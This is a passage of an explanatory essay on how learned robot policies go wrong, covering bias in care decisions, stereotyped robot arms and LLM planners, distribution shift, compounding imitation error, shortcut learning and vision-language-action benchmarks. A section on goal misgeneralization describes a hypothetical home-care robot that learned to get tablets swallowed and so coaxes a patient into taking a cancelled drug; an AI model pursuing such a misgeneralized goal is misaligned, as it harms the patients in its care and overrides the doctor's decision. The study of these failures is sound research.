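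With correct records, the same feature, the district, could protect group B. The robot that cannot see confusion calls a nurse if the risk exceeds 17 per cent. The risk is 35 per cent in the north and 11 per cent elsewhere, so a robot with access to the district would call for northern patients, including nine-tenths of group B. If the district were deleted, the robot would again accept every refusal. Whether a stand-in feature does harm therefore depends on what is recorded about the people it picks out, and the makers cannot determine this from a list of features. Location has also caused problems in practice. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which algorithms that plan routes for delivery robots inherited a city's segregation by age and race.

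### When the robot produces its own data

A robot's decisions also affect what people later learn about them. If the home-care robot calls a nurse, she finds out whether the patient needed her. If it accepts the refusal and leaves, the refusal looks harmless in the log, even if the patient fell ill the next day, unless someone linked the illness to the refusal.

Suppose the company retrains the robot every year on its own log, and each version recognises half of the cases in group B that its training data marked as needing a nurse. The first version finds 30 of the 60. Its log marks only those 30, so the next version finds 15, and the one after that seven or eight. In the log, group B appears to need less help every year. The company could break the cycle by sending a nurse to a random sample of patients whose refusals the robot had accepted. These visits cost money and intrude on people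 who wanted to be left alone, but data from the robot alone cannot replace them.

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) predicted that robots that keep learning among people would reproduce and amplify disparities. Their experiment did not test this prediction, because it used a robot that had already finished learning.

### Stereotypes in a robot arm

Hundt and colleagues describe that experiment as the first to show a robot acting on racial and sexual stereotypes. They tested a published system that had learned to control a robot arm by imitation and that included CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned from captioned web images to match pictures with text. In a simulation, they placed two blocks in front of the arm, each bearing a passport-style photograph of a person who had stated their own race and sex for a research database. The arm received one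 of 62 commands, such as to pack the "doctor block" or the "criminal block" in a brown box, and could make up to three moves. The researchers ran 1.3 million trials.

Across all commands, the arm packed blocks with men's faces in about 50 per cent of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40 per cent. It also packed white faces more often than Asian, Latino or Black ones. The researchers then compared specific commands with the neutral "person block", using the rate for white men as the baseline. The arm chose Black men about 10 per cent more often when the command contained "criminal", and Latino men about 10 per cent more often when it contained "janitor". It chose women of every ethnicity less often for "doctor", and Black and Latina women more often for "homemaker".

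The arm itself had been trained to move objects on a table, and Hundt and colleagues attribute the stereotypes to CLIP. OpenAI keeps CLIP's training data private, so outsiders cannot trace the associations to particular pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) instead studied a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, using software to find almost 200 million people in the pictures and label their apparent gender and race. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. A linear formula based on how often each gender appeared with a given term in the collection predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in models trained on it, including versions of CLIP.

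This is good evidence that a model's associations come largely from its data, at least for gender. Race is harder to count, since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the software. Girrbach and colleagues also cite studies in which models trained on a larger collection of two billion images showed more bias, so adding web data does not solve the problem.

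Hundt and colleagues give more ordinary examples in reply to the objection that nobody would order a robot to pack a criminal. A child might ask a toy robot for the doctor doll, or a warehouse robot might handle packages with faces on them. They also argue that the robot should have done nothing in response to most of their commands, since a photograph cannot show who is a criminal or a doctor. The arm left both blocks alone in 33 per cent of trials, compared with the 100 per cent expected of a robot with its emergency stop pressed.

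The objection is partly right about the "criminal" result, which mainly shows an association inside the network. The general gap between men's and women's faces is more worrying for everyday robots, because a robot may need to pick out a person to serve her. But the arm handled photographs on simulated blocks, and the gap may be larger or smaller with real people in a room.

### Telling the robot who it is dealing with

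Many newer robots use a language model to plan their actions, and the model's input may include a description of the person the robot is dealing with. In an audit first posted in 2024 and later revised, Azeem and colleagues tested how such descriptions affect the model's output. They used a common robotics method in which the model assigns a probability to each available action and the robot takes the most probable one. A typical prompt described a rescue robot that gives people low, medium or high priority, then identified a person by nationality, disability, religion or some other characteristic.

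GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, assigned low trust to workmates described as blind, paralysed, "mute" or "gypsy". Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave a probability of at least 0.7 to treating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as a high security risk. GPT-3.5 also predicted that a "gypsy" would have a dirty office but did not predict this for a "Romani" person. Both words refer to the same people, so the model had evidently learned the connotations of the word "gypsy".

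Some results went against dominant groups, with both models giving low rescue priority to white people, able-bodied people and cisgender men. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive because it fits what researchers know about who is most vulnerable in disasters. However, knowing that someone is white barely helps a rescuer judge whether they are trapped, and a robot that relied on race would be using a stereotype, even if the stereotype favoured disadvantaged people.

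Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are also artificial because they deliberately included personal characteristics that were irrelevant to the task. They warn that some tasks, such as guessing a person's security risk from their identity, are inherently discriminatory. Information about personal characteristics can reach a robot even if an engineer does not supply it. When Yoldas and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, to describe 3,346 street scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked to. If a robot passed such descriptions to a language model for planning, the planner would receive the pedestrian's gender whether or not the engineer intended it.

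Yoldas and colleagues removed those mentions and kept 3,157 scenes in which a pedestrian wanted to cross. They then added one characteristic at a time and asked language models whether the car should stop. Since nothing else in a scene changed, any difference in the answers must come from the added words. Qwen-3, an open model with 8 billion weights, stopped for 92 per cent of pedestrians of unstated gender but only 61 per cent of those described as female. For "paralysed" pedestrians the rate was 10 per cent, though the word is an odd way to describe someone about to walk across a road, which might explain part of that figure. Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time, and its rate for "paralysed" pedestrians was slightly lower, at 95 per cent.

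A second test used photographs, in which the researchers could not change one characteristic and keep the rest of the scene the same. They instead compared pictures that the model had classified as ones where the pedestrian wanted to cross and the car had to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 per cent of the pedestrians it classified as fair-skinned and for none it classified as dark-skinned. Yoldas and colleagues call this test less robust because differences between the scenes could affect the result. The low rates also call for caution about what the test measures, since a model that drives on in over nine out of ten cases where it has classified stopping as necessary is unfit to drive, whatever the pedestrian's skin colour.

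The study closest to the home-care robot, *Encoding Inequity* (Korpan, 2025), tested a language model rather than a robot. Korpan asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a caregiving robot for people with 138 different labels, from "Bangladeshi person" to "person with dementia", and to describe its character, its duties and a typical scene. On an automatic measure of emotional tone, descriptions for disabled people were less positive on average (0.125) than those for people labelled by age or by race and nationality (0.153). Sentences for disabled people and for older or younger people were also shorter than those for racial and national groups. Korpan sees a risk of less affirming care. This is possible, but a text about helping someone with an illness naturally contains more negative words, and the study cannot show whether a robot would behave differently towards the patient.

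### Who gets the extra work?

A robot can also divide work unfairly between people. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to take a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two personnel officers, whose offices were equally far away. The officers were described to the robot's model as Tom, 25 and Asian, and Mary, 55 and American. Across 100 runs, three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and o1) consistently sent the robot to Mary. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because she seemed more experienced with sensitive matters, which would mean that a favourable stereotype left her with all the work.

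Tom and Mary differ in age, gender and background, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Models also sometimes favour an option because of its place in a list, so the model may have preferred Mary's office because it was listed second. A follow-up test makes that explanation unlikely. Liu and colleagues randomised the personal details before the model received them, and the more they randomised them, the more evenly the robot shared out its errands. If the model had preferred Mary's office because of its position, changing the personal details would have made no difference.

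Liu and colleagues added noise to personal details by a method called differential privacy. It ensures that no output is more than e^ε times as likely for one person's details as for another's, where ε is an adjustable setting. For a yes-or-no detail, a program can achieve this by reporting the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 95 per cent at ε = 3 and 50 per cent at ε = 0. Liu and colleagues proved that lowering ε also lowers an upper limit on the difference in burden between groups. They caution that hiding personal details can make decisions worse if the task requires them, as in clinical work. A home-care robot that did not know a patient's age might be fairer in some respects but more dangerous in others.

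### Are newer models, or nurses, any better?

Several of these results come from models that are now old, and later ones often do better. In the text-based driving test of Yoldas and colleagues, GPT-4o stopped almost every time, and most differences between groups were not statistically significant. One significant difference, between Jewish pedestrians and those of other religions, was about half a percentage point. But GPT-4o also sent the errands to Mary. Making models larger does not solve the problem by itself. *AccessEval* (2025) compared language models' answers to ordinary questions and to versions that mentioned a disability. Larger models made fewer factual mistakes, but their answers were not reliably better in tone or less stereotyped.

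Newer models also refuse more requests, which would have helped in Hundt's experiment, where refusal was usually the right answer. Refusal does not help when a robot has a legitimate task, such as bringing someone a tablet, because the request itself is not offensive. Refusals can even make bias harder to find, since a model that declines to name a person's skin colour may still respond to it. GPT-4o would not state the gender or ethnicity of people in photographs, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave it out of their second test.

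There is much less evidence about vision-language-action models, which output movements directly. Published audits of these models for demographic bias seem to be very rare, if any exist. Researchers have tested the vision-language models that engineers build them from. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tested five for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, and the least biased scored 98 on a scale where 0 means no bias. They also found that auditors have to ask the same question in several ways to get reliable results. It is unknown how much of this bias carries over into a finished robot's movements. Later training on thousands of demonstrations might weaken the biased associations or leave them intact.

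The alternative to a learned robot is usually a person, and people are biased too, so a robot that is slightly unfair to group B might still be an improvement on the hurried nurses. Bias is also easier to test in a machine, because researchers can show a model the same 3,157 scenes again with one word changed, which no one can do with a driver or a nurse. But nurses differ, so a patient whose refusal one nurse accepts too readily may meet a more careful one the next day, while a robot with a fixed policy repeats its error at every visit and in every home that uses the same software. The comparison can therefore justify a robot only after someone has measured bias in both the robot and the staff, group by group, and Hundt, Azeem, Yoldas, Liu and their colleagues tested only machines.

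### Rebalancing and its limits

The standard remedy is to rebalance the data by collecting more cases from the smaller group or counting each of its cases more heavily. Korpan suggests reweighting training data for caregiving robots as a topic for future research.

Reweighting does little for the robot that could not tell groups A and B apart. If each case from group B counts nine times, the two groups have equal weight, and the average need for a nurse rises from 15 to 35 per cent. That is still below half, so a robot that minimises errors goes on accepting every refusal. The policy changes only when each group B case counts more than 36 times, and then the robot calls a nurse for everyone and is wrong about 90 per cent of group A. Counting the same records more often does not give the robot a way to recognise who needs help. New cases could help if someone also recorded what distinguishes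 these patients, such as whether they had understood the question.

Reweighting is more useful when the robot has the necessary information but neglects it because that information matters in so few cases. However, it cannot correct unfair labels. If each of the hurried nurses' records counts nine times, their habit also gets nine times the weight in training.

Designers who use reinforcement learning can instead subtract points for unequal results between groups. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) did this in a simulated game and reduced one measure of this disparity by up to 50 to 60 per cent. The penalty was harder to enforce when members of different groups did not affect each other's results, as is usually the case for patients in separate homes.

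Equal error rates should not be the only target. The home-care robot could equalise its error rates between groups A and B by tossing a coin at every refusal. It would then be wrong half the time in both groups, and an audit that looked only for differences between them would find none.

Hundt and colleagues write that "merely correcting disparities will be insufficient". Rebalancing could have made their robot arm pack faces from every group equally often when told to pack the criminal, but every one of those actions would still have been wrong. They add that a model trained on much of the web can fail in more ways than anyone can test, so a developer who removes one stereotype cannot know how many remain. They recommend that developers pause, rework or even wind down systems that act out stereotypes until someone has shown them to be "safe, effective, and just".

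The first argument is convincing for tasks that no robot should perform. But when a patient refuses a heart drug, there is a right answer about whether they need a nurse, and better data can bring the robot closer to it. The second argument does apply to the home-care robot if its makers build on a model trained on web images, because correcting their own 1,000 records may leave that model's associations in place.

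## What does a robot do in situations its training data did not cover?

Even fair and accurate records can leave out most situations. The 1,000 home-care records leave out at least 1,047,576 combinations of the robot's twenty yes-or-no facts, and the robot may have to act in any of them. For each missing combination, a rule could give either answer, "accept" or "call a nurse", without contradicting any record. So at least 2^1,047,576 different rules fit the records equally well, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Training produces one of these rules, but the records alone do not determine which.

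A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a robot's training data and those it meets in use. After such a shift, rules that agree on every training record can give opposite answers. The resulting errors affect rare kinds of patient first, which is one reason error rates differ between groups.

A policy with three weights is enough to show the problem. Let x₁ again be 1 if the patient seems confused, and let x₂ now be 1 if he is lying in bed. In the records, every confused patient was in bed and every lucid one was up. Nurses stepped in for 95 per cent of the confused patients and 5 per cent of the lucid ones. Each row of this table is a policy that reproduces those rates.

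| Weights (w₁, w₂, b) | Confused, in bed | Lucid, up | Confused, in an armchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8, 0, −2.9 | calls in 95% | calls in 5% | calls in 95% |
| 2.9, 2.9, −2.9 | calls in 95% | calls in 5% | calls in 50% |
| 0, 5.8, −2.9 | calls in 95% | calls in 5% | calls in 5% |

Training that starts with the weights at zero leads to the policy in the middle row. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record, each adjustment changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so they stay equal. What the robot does for a confused patient in an armchair then depends on a coin toss. Other starting weights would lead to other policies, and the makers could not choose between them by testing on held-back records, because confused patients are in bed in those records too and every row gets the same score.

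### How small errors add up

A robot's own actions can also take it into situations its training data did not cover. The robot carrying its tray down a corridor, for example, may have learned from recordings of a nurse who always walked down the middle. If it drifts a few centimetres to the left, the wall looks closer than in any recording, and the data contain no example of steering back. Its next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong, and it may drift further. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem around 1990, when he trained a small network to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon University. He shifted and rotated the camera images so that the van seemed to have strayed, and paired each altered image with the steering that would bring it back.

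A robot's mistakes can compound by leading it into situations its training data did not cover. If it wrongly accepts a patient's refusal of medication on Monday and again on Tuesday, on Wednesday it meets a patient who has missed two doses. The training records include no such patient, because the nurses would have stepped in on Monday.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much worse a robot can perform than the demonstrator it copies. They consider a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the robot's policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's in an average fraction ε of the steps, measured in situations the demonstrator visits, the robot's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

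For a task of T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001, the bound is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The robot may therefore lose an average of ten steps out of a hundred, although it errs only once in a thousand steps. This can happen if all the errors fall at the first step. The robot could err there with probability 0.1 and never again in familiar situations, and its error rate over the 100 steps would still average 0.001. If it cannot recover from that first error, it loses all 100 steps, so its average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If errors are equally likely at every step, the loss is about half as large, because a late error spoils fewer steps.

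In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The robot acts, and the teacher labels the situations it reaches with what he would have done. The makers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. In a kart-racing game, more recordings of a good driver barely helped because the laps were so alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, the policy no longer fell off the track. With DAgger, the extra cost is of order Tε, which in the example is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 instead of 10.

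That figure assumes that the network is right 99.9 per cent of the time in the situations the robot itself reaches, which it may struggle to achieve. It also assumes that errors are easy to correct. If the teacher could recover from any error with an added loss of at most u, the bound is about uTε, which is 0.1 for u = 1 and 1 for u = 10. If the robot gives a patient someone else's tablets, nobody can undo the error, so u may be as large as 100 and the advantage disappears. The robot also has to make errors in order to learn from them, so a nurse would have to accompany it to patients' homes, or the makers would need a realistic simulator.

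*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, showed that plain copying can also avoid the quadratic growth. If the copied policy has probability δ of departing from the demonstrator at any point in a task, the extra cost is at most δ times the maximum cost of a whole task, which is δT if each step costs up to 1. The paper proves that δ can fall with the number of demonstrations at a rate that does not depend on T, provided that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy uses the same weights at every step, and training maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to T. If a task either succeeds or fails, so that its total cost is at most 1, the extra cost need not grow with T at all. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but it holds ε fixed as tasks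 get longer, even though longer demonstrations also supply more examples.

The problem is worse for movements, which vary continuously, so a copied movement is nearly always slightly off. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that the error can then grow exponentially with T, even if the demonstrator moves smoothly and the machine naturally damps small disturbances. The exceptions are when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, or when the policy is not a smooth, fixed function of the present situation. Many current robot policies meet the second condition because they choose movements partly at random or commit to several movements in advance.

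### Right answers for the wrong reason

Compounding error explains how a robot gets into unfamiliar situations. Many rules can fit the same training data, and the robot's behaviour in those situations depends on which one it has learned. Researchers have named some typical ways that rule can be wrong.

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's decision without causing it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) by training policies on recordings of video games. In one version, the screen also showed the player's previous action. Players usually repeat what they did a moment ago, so this made the recorded actions easier to predict. But policies trained this way played much worse, because they had learned to repeat the previous action.

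In the home-care recordings, a nurse who has decided to stay might pull a chair up to the bed. A network that learns from these images could take the chair as the sign that a patient needs help, and it would do very well on recordings held back for testing. When the robot visits alone, nobody pulls up a chair, so it would never call a nurse.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. The chair is an unusual one, because the nurse's own decision put it there. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures correctly when they followed this pattern, but it failed when the shapes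 changed places, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. For the home-care robot, lying in bed was such a shortcut. A robot with a camera could learn many more, such as treating handrails as a sign that someone needs help because it was trained in a nursing home where residents often do.

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained character still cleared the obstacles expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was for reaching the coin, but in training, running right had always earned that reward.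 Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

Suppose the home-care robot trains in a simulator that rewards it for keeping patients healthy, and every simulated patient benefits from every prescribed drug. The robot could then learn to get tablets swallowed, rather than to keep patients well, and still earn the same reward. If it does, and a doctor later cancels a real patient's drug, the robot will wait for a good moment, offer a glass of water and get the patient to take the drug anyway. Its skill makes the error more dangerous, since a clumsy robot might spill the water and do no harm.

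### How far success falls when objects move

LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks from 2023, is the most common test for vision-language-action models. A robot arm has to put a bowl on a stove, for example, or a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Models usually train on 50 demonstrations of each task, and the standard test consists of 2,000 attempts at 40 tasks. Many models now succeed in more than 95 per cent of attempts. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with objects moved by amounts too small to see.

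The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero when the objects' positions changed. π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, scored between 8 and 38 per cent, depending on the group of tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the spot where it had been, and when they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when the instruction combined the two tasks.

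In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how seven kinds of change affected ten models or versions of models. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of these models. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera angle | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
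| Arm's starting position | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Some of the higher numbers are less reassuring than they look. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target itself was moved, which suggests that they had learned where the target usually is. The models coped with changes in lighting largely because of the wrist camera, which sees the object from close up. Three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts with the other camera blacked out.

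Rewording the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success comparatively little, so Fei and colleagues tested whether it was following instructions at all. They gave it a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task. A home-care robot with this fault would tend to bring the usual tablets even when the patient asked for something else.

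*APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) explains why models learn to ignore instructions. A demonstration contains hundreds of camera images, each paired with its own movement, but only one instruction. If each scene in the training data comes with a single task, the model can predict the movement from the image alone and doesn't need to learn to use the instruction. APT therefore leaves out language when it first trains the part of the network that produces movements, and adds the instructions afterwards.

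Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for a shortcut in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained a model on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the views. The model never completed the instructed task. It scored 0.73 on a measure of how often it instead carried out a task that it had seen from that camera view in training.

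Real robots show similar failures. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught a small robot arm to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by five centimetres. The π0.5 model did both tasks almost perfectly. It failed when told to rotate the banana, although it had learned the movement and could recognise the object.

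### A dispute about the instructions

The worst LIBERO-PRO results may partly reflect a fault in the benchmark. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes the fault, which users had already raised on the project's public discussion pages. The tests that change the task or its wording put a new instruction inside the task file. But the program that loads the file takes the instruction from the unchanged file name, and the usual test software passes this old instruction to the robot. A robot could therefore do exactly what it was told in the changed-task test and score zero, while in the rewording test it would receive the original words.

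According to the same discussion, π0.5 was retested with both versions of the instruction. In the changed-task test, it succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts with the old instruction and 26 per cent with the new one. In the rewording test, it succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts with either version. Singh and Kanjilal caution that these figures have not been peer reviewed and that they did not repeat the runs. They also could not establish which instruction was used for each published score.

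If the new figures are right, π0.5 follows an unfamiliar instruction about a quarter of the time, which is far more often than the published 1 per cent but far less often than it succeeds at familiar tasks. This dispute does not affect the results for moved objects, because the instruction in those tests is supposed to stay the same. In the second evaluation, π0.5 succeeded in 27 per cent of those tests, close to the published average of 21 per cent.

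The dispute affects later papers that reuse the published scores. Xu and colleagues report that APT averages 27 per cent across the moved-object and changed-task tests, against 11 per cent for π0.5. With the new figures, π0.5 would also average about 27 per cent.

Singh and Kanjilal found a separate fault in a further test, which moves the target by up to 35 centimetres. At the largest distance in one direction, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other direction, the test files sometimes place the basket off the table. No policy could succeed in those cases, so a score of zero there is little evidence of the robot's ability.

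### Models that lose less

Success on the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus rose considerably within a year. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 98.2 per cent of attempts on the original LIBERO and 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 is only 2.1 points behind. When the arm starts in an unusual position, the new model succeeds in 96.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.6 per cent for π0. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model, ABot-M0, succeeds in 96.75 per cent of attempts on LIBERO and 80.03 per cent across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, without further training for them.

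Part of this progress comes from training on more varied data. Kim and colleagues altered the viewpoint, surroundings and image quality of their recordings. They also trained the network to predict what would happen next in a form that these alterations do not affect. Its success rate fell from 81.6 per cent to an average of 69.1 per cent under visual changes. A model trained on the same altered recordings without the prediction averaged only 38.2 per cent, so the extra variety was not enough by itself. In the test with swapped camera views, the full method raised success from zero to 58 per cent and cut the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05.

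For RageVLA, Singh and Kanjilal used a program that moved and rotated the objects in LIBERO's demonstrations, then recalculated the arm's path so that its motion relative to each object stayed the same. The program replayed the results in the simulator and kept the 132,610 runs that completed the task as training data. Besides camera images, the network receives a list of detected objects and their positions. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled this list but left the images unchanged, the success rate fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, so the robot was acting on the positions rather than replaying a stored movement.

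They then moved the target along one axis of the table, with these success rates for RageVLA and π0.5:

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |

RageVLA has less than a tenth as many weights as π0.5, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. But the training data varied the objects' positions and not their appearance, which is consistent with RageVLA's remaining weakness. When objects looked different, it succeeded in only 45 per cent of the longest tasks, compared with 92 per cent for π0.5. The results come from one training run in simulation, and all the objects were from LIBERO.

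A different approach uses a general reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before each move. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. At each step the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons about the task, and outputs where the gripper should go next. It was trained without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the simulator reported success and 0 otherwise.

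Training raised the success rate of Tang and colleagues' model on LIBERO from 1.6 to 74.4 per cent. This is well below the 96.9 per cent for π0.5, but the model lost only about 12 points on both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. It succeeded in 57.5 per cent of attempts when objects changed places and in 57.4 per cent when the instruction named a new task in a familiar scene. Tang and colleagues compare the second figure with 0.75 per cent for π0.5, which they took from the disputed LIBERO-PRO results. The newer figure for π0.5 is 26 per cent, still less than half their model's rate.

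The skill also carried over to a real two-armed robot that the model had not used in training. After further training in a second simulator, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the untrained model succeeded in none. With only 30 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent. Much of the success depends on long reasoning. At a low reasoning setting, the LIBERO score fell to 21.9 per cent. At the high setting, reasoning takes about four seconds per move on fast hardware, and occasionally more than half a minute. That delay is acceptable for picking up a block but too long for catching a glass that a patient has knocked over.

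Models have improved most clearly at coping with an unusual starting position. None of the models that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025 succeeded in much more than half of its attempts after that change. The best model now succeeds almost every time, although the change still lowered the score of Tang's model by 36.5 points. *ΔWAM* lists changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene as unsolved. Even in the best results reported here, models still fail in nearly half of their attempts at new tasks in a familiar scene. Developers now vary the same things in training that the benchmarks vary in testing, so a high score is weaker evidence of how a model will handle changes that nobody thought to include.

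### From moved bowls to refused medicine

All these tests measure whether an object ends up in the right place. A simulator can check that automatically, but it has no such check for whether the robot should have accepted a refusal. Even success at every LIBERO task therefore provides no evidence about a robot's judgement of patients.

The methods that made robots steadier are also hard to apply to other tasks. Singh and Kanjilal could turn LIBERO's 6,500 human demonstrations into 132,610 runs because they knew that when a bowl moves, the arm has to follow it. The makers of the home-care robot would need to know how changing a record affects whether the robot should refuse. The nurse's decision probably still holds if they move the visit from ten to eleven, but it may not if they add a daughter who insists that her father take the drug. People would have to judge such variants one by one,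 or the makers would have to write a program to label them, which would mean writing the rule that the robot was supposed to learn.

A reasoning model might do better because it has learned from a great deal of text, some of which presumably discusses consent and dementia. In a demonstration by Tang and colleagues, a robot had to test whether a liquid was alkaline. The model chose the right one of three chemicals, although its robot training had included no chemistry. It may be able to use what it has learned about patients in the same way. But Tang and colleagues tested it on reasoning, coding, vision and handling objects, not on decisions about people. Delphi had also learned from a great deal of text, and that did not prevent its worst verdicts.

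A robot with a wrong goal can do more harm if it is more capable. If the home-care robot has learned to get the patient to swallow every tablet, it is more likely to give the patient the cancelled drug when it can find the glass wherever it stands.

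## Why can people not read a learned decision process?

If the makers of the home-care robot could read its policy like a page of instructions, they could find a shortcut or a wrong goal before the robot entered a home. They would notice, for example, that it calls a nurse for any patient lying in bed, confused or not. Several obstacles prevent them from reading it, and some are much easier to remove than others.

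### Secrecy, skill and scale

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or government may keep a program secret, or people may lack the technical skill to read it. The third form is a mismatch between machine learning and human thought. Training adjusts many numbers at once to improve a score, which mathematicians call optimisation in many dimensions. People think about a few ideas at a time and need each one to mean something, which Burrell calls "human-scale reasoning".

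COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is an example of a decision process that people cannot read because it is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that experts designed it, and that people could probably understand its formula if the owner did not treat it as a trade secret. Publishing the formula would solve most of the problem.

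Publishing the home-care robot's software would not let people read how it makes decisions. The training program may be only a few hundred lines long, and an engineer could explain each line to a nurse, so secrecy and lack of skill would no longer be obstacles to understanding it. But the robot's decisions depend on its weights, a long file of numbers that even the engineers who trained the policy cannot read.

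### A one-line rule as a network

Suppose the robot should call a nurse if the dose is critical or the patient has missed two doses. A person can write this rule in one line. Now let x₁ be 1 if the dose is critical and x₂ be 1 if the patient has missed two doses, and let each be 0 otherwise. A small neural network can compute the same rule like this:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
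- output = h₁ − h₂

Engineers call the intermediate results h₁ and h₂ hidden units. The robot calls a nurse if the output is 1 and accepts the refusal if it is 0.

| Critical dose (x₁) | Two doses missed (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The network gives the right output in all four cases, but neither hidden unit represents a single condition. The first unit counts how many of the conditions hold, and the second is 1 only when both do. The network computes "or" by subtracting the second unit's value from the first's, so no hidden unit represents "or" either.

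Anyone who remembers some algebra can work this out, but a fault would be easy to miss. If training had produced h₁ − 2h₂ instead, the output in the last row would be 0, and the robot would walk away from a patient who had refused a critical dose after missing two others. Any nurse would object to the rule "call if exactly one of the conditions holds" if it were written out, but in the network the only sign of it is a 2 where there should be a 1.

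Engineers also cannot learn to recognise a rule by its numbers, because different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. For example, if h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and the output is h₁ + h₂, all four answers stay the same, even though one unit now represents the critical dose.

Burrell describes the same difficulty in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network did not divide the task into such features. Researchers now try to recover recognisable features that are mixed together in a network's internal activity, for example with sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into many separate parts.

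### Why size is only part of the problem

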